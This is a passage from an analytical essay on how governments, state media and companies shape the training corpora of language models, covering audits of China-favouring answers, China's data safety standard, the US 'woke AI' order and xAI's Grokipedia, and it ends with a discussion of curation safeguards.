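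All three sets moved the model in that direction, but the scripted news moved it most. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages both answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news called China a democratic country. The effect also appeared in other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese.

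The fourth study put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated to hide the language of the question. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75 percent of the time. On questions that weren't about China, the figure was 53 percent, close to chance. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figure was 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus, both higher than for smaller models from the same companies. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had typed.

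The last study covered 37 other countries. Each is home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its national language, so its own media probably supply much of the text in that language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers tended to favor its government when the question was in the national language instead of English.

### Which of these results show a cause

Only the Llama experiment varied the training text, so only it shows directly that training on scripted news changes a model's answers. Its conditions favoured a large effect, because all the extra text came from one source and came last in training, when new text tends to have the most influence. In a commercial corpus, such text is a small share and is mixed in with everything else.

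The comparisons between Chinese and English questions are also experiments, but they vary the language of the question. The language changes the answer, and there are several possible reasons. For example, Chinese people with no connection to the government may write more warmly about China than foreigners do, or companies may post-train their models differently in each language. The memorised phrases show that models were probably trained on state media, but not that this changed their answers.

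The 37-country result is a correlation, and countries with a free press differ from the rest in many other ways, such as wealth and how much their people publish online. The researchers ruled out the simplest alternative, that some languages produce friendlier answers, by asking about the United States and China in the same languages. They accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence best explains all six together. They seem right about the direction of the effect, but its size in commercial models is unknown. Most of the audits used models from 2024, though the paper's companion website reports repeats of three of the six studies with models current in 2026.

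Governments also influence a corpus by keeping text out of it. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) trained on Chinese Wikipedia with those trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia. Words such as "democracy" and "freedom" had different associations in the two sets. These differences affected how a program that used the embeddings classified text as positive or negative.

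### China's rules and official corpora

Direct control appears to affect a model's answers more than state media's influence on web text does. When Waight and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, the same questions about China, DeepSeek-R1 gave the answer more favourable to China on 99 percent of the questions.

DeepSeek and other companies helped draft China's national standard for chatbots, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports the registration process for services that could influence public opinion. An earlier version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, told companies to submit a safety assessment when they registered. Officials also review a model's training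 data, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Chinese censors reportedly test AI models to embody 'socialist values'*, citing a *Financial Times* report.

The standard lists 29 kinds of "illegal and unhealthy" content in training data. Many would be familiar to developers elsewhere, such as pornography, ethnic hatred and breaches of privacy. The list also includes content it treats as a threat to the state, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system and content that harms the "national image".

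Before collecting text from a website or dataset, a company must check a random sample of it. If more than 5 percent of the sample falls into the listed categories, the company may not use the source. For example, if 6,000 of a newspaper's 100,000 articles fell into those categories, the company would lose the other 94,000 too. Companies must also filter all the text they collect and "reasonably" combine foreign text with domestic text. "Foreign" includes text from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and the standard doesn't define a reasonable ratio.

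Assessors then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and no more than 4 percent (160 of 4,000) may contain listed content. This measures how much forbidden text got through the filters but not how much harmless text they removed, which is what matters to people whose writing they reject.

To comply, a company needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should answer, covering subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so it can't just make the model silent about politics. The model needs acceptable things to say, which official corpora can supply.

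The Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, has built a "mainstream values corpus" and uses it in a writing system for government offices. In June 2026, its website opened a platform that gives media organisations tools to clean, label and securely share text for corpora, according to the newspaper's *推动媒体深度融合 提高舆论引导能力* ("Promote Deep Media Integration, Improve the Ability to Guide Public Opinion", 2026). The Chinese internet regulator's research institute has a model built around Xi Jinping's political philosophy, according to CDO Magazine's *China Introduces LLM Based on Xi Jinping's Philosophy*.

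China also wants other countries to use its data. *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows* (Pierson and Wang, *New York Times*, August 2026) describes a government plan for China to become a major supplier of training data by the end of 2028. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory already gives away a large corpus called WanJuan, which is designed to fit "mainstream Chinese values". It is available in Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese.

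Much of this effort has little to do with politics. In July, for example, the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026) launched a corpus of research papers, patents and scientific books. Progress is uneven, and *Construction, Sharing and Opening of AI Public Corpora* (2026), a study of local governments, describes China's public corpora as still at an exploratory stage. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the national standard, doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter rules while Chinese companies compete so hard.

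The resulting models carry official views. Colville, Yang and colleagues, in *Guided Intelligence*, tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some that had built on Chinese models, and found official guidance in all of them. Removing a model's refusals often left this guidance in place, because it also affects the answers the model gives. A Swedish government agency that counters foreign influence paid for the study, which is qualitative and can't separate the effect of the pretraining text from that of post-training.

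*Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), a draft of a companion standard, would require developers to record the source of every item, such as its web address. Such records can support accountability, but they would also let an inspector find and remove everything from a newspaper that had fallen out of favour.

### The American order on "woke AI"

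In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. These must be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. A vendor that breaks the rules can lose its contract and be charged for removing its model.

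In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into contracts and to collect documents such as model cards, in which developers summarise how they trained and tested a model. Agencies can ask for more detail about training, but the order tells the budget office to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable.

Neither document lists text that a corpus must include or leave out, so neither controls training data as China's standard does. They could still affect it indirectly. A company that feared losing contracts might filter its corpus, much as some radio stations avoided controversy under the Fairness Doctrine. It would more likely change its post-training or system prompt, which costs far less. When an order demands neutrality but names only one side's ideas, companies can reasonably guess which complaints the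 government will take seriously.

### Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge

In June 2025, Elon Musk wrote on X that his company xAI would use its Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then train a new model on the result. He also asked users to send in "divisive facts" for training.

The rewritten page about the Duluth lynchings in *Safety Pretraining* shows how easily rewriting can lose important facts. *Safety Pretraining* rewrote only unsafe pages, whereas under Musk's plan one company's model would determine what counts as an error in every subject.

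A plan is not evidence that xAI has trained a model this way, and outsiders couldn't tell from Grok's answers, because cheaper methods can produce a similar slant. Waight and colleagues mention that in May 2025 Grok repeatedly brought up South Africa's racial politics. xAI traced this to a change in the software that governs Grok's responses, which is separate from the training corpus.

Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, is the closest public example of what such rewriting might look like. It opened with about 885,000 articles that Grok had written or adapted, many of them from Wikipedia. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the articles. Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared the two encyclopedias and found that Grokipedia more often cites sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. Grokipedia also has no community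 of editors who could openly disagree with Musk, as Wikipedia's editors could with their co-founder about the article on Gaza.

Grokipedia's articles can reach other companies' models. In January 2026, the *Guardian* reported that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia in several answers. Those citations came from web searches, but a crawler could collect the same pages for pretraining.

### Whether open curation helps the powerful

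Critics of choosing text for its values fear that the method will mostly benefit people who already have power. Alex Colville, who co-wrote *Guided Intelligence*, told Pierson and Wang that exporting Chinese data would give authoritarian states more power "to dictate a chatbot's values". The fear applies to democracies and companies too, because a method used to train a model not to deceive people could also be used to train it to admire a president.

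Defenders reply that someone's choices influence every corpus, even one nobody has examined. Hannah Waight, quoted in Rediff's *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026), says that AI "learns from information environments that have already been shaped by institutions and power". Chinese officials make a similar argument, since most training text is in English and, in their view, reflects Western thinking.

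As far as anyone knows, no American company meant to train its models on scripts from China's Publicity Department. But state media are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers and try to block crawlers. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal, repeats the same phrases and writes in a language with little other text online. A smaller test with vaccine schedules suggested that public health agencies can have this kind of influence too. Training on the web as it is therefore favours institutions with these advantages, whether or not they deserve the influence.

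This doesn't fully answer the critics, because a deliberate bias can be worse than the accidental one it replaces. An accidental bias varies from topic to topic, and opponents can publish against it. Someone who controls the corpus can apply one view to every topic and discard whatever opponents publish.

Open curation is easiest to defend when its rules don't depend on what a text argues. For example, a developer could count a heavily copied passage only once, whoever wrote it. Duplicate documents had already been removed from CulturaX, so the rule would have to catch copied passages inside pages that otherwise differ. It would reduce the influence of scripted news without anyone judging which governments spread propaganda, but it would also reduce the influence of repeated health advice.

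### Comparing the safeguards

Having many corpora helps only if they come from different sources. The Iowa newspapers had 24 editors, but one agency supplied them all. Similarly, many web corpora start from Common Crawl, so another filtered copy of it adds little independence. New text in languages with little text online would probably help more, because a single institution can most easily dominate the text in those languages. Developers also find a free official corpus most attractive in those languages.

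Codes of conduct, a union and the support of journalism schools gave Breed's reporters some professional independence from their owners. Some reporters at Breed's old newspaper also resisted quietly by exaggerating the patriotic phrases their publisher liked until the articles read as mockery. Breed still thought these defences were too weak for a democracy's needs, and the people who choose training text have fewer of them. A classifier also applies whatever threshold it is given, whereas reporters might be reluctant to follow an owner's instructions. Data staff would need their own code of conduct and protection from dismissal if they report a politically motivated change.

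Publishing a policy is useful, but China's standard shows that it doesn't always protect the people affected. Anyone can read the standard's list of forbidden content and its 4 percent limit, which is more than most American developers reveal about their filters. But reading the list doesn't help a Chinese newspaper that fails the test. Publication works as a safeguard where courts, journalists or competitors can act on what they read.

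A limit on which values a developer may target addresses the critics' fear more directly. A government's rules can protect other people, as a rule against ethnic hatred does, or protect the government itself, as a rule against harming the national image does. A developer could promise not to use filters, weights or synthetic documents to make a model more favourable to the company, its owner, a government or a political party. That promise would clearly allow documents that teach honesty. Documents that teach a model to accept correction are harder to classify, because they make the model safer when responsible people control it but also more useful to people who would misuse it.

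Outsiders could partly check such a promise without seeing the corpus. They could ask a model the same questions about several governments, parties and company owners, in several languages, and look for unexplained favouritism, as Waight and colleagues did for China. For example, they could ask Grok to assess Musk's record and then those of his competitors. Such a test can reveal a slant, but an inspector would still need the developer's training records to find out whether it came from the pretraining text.
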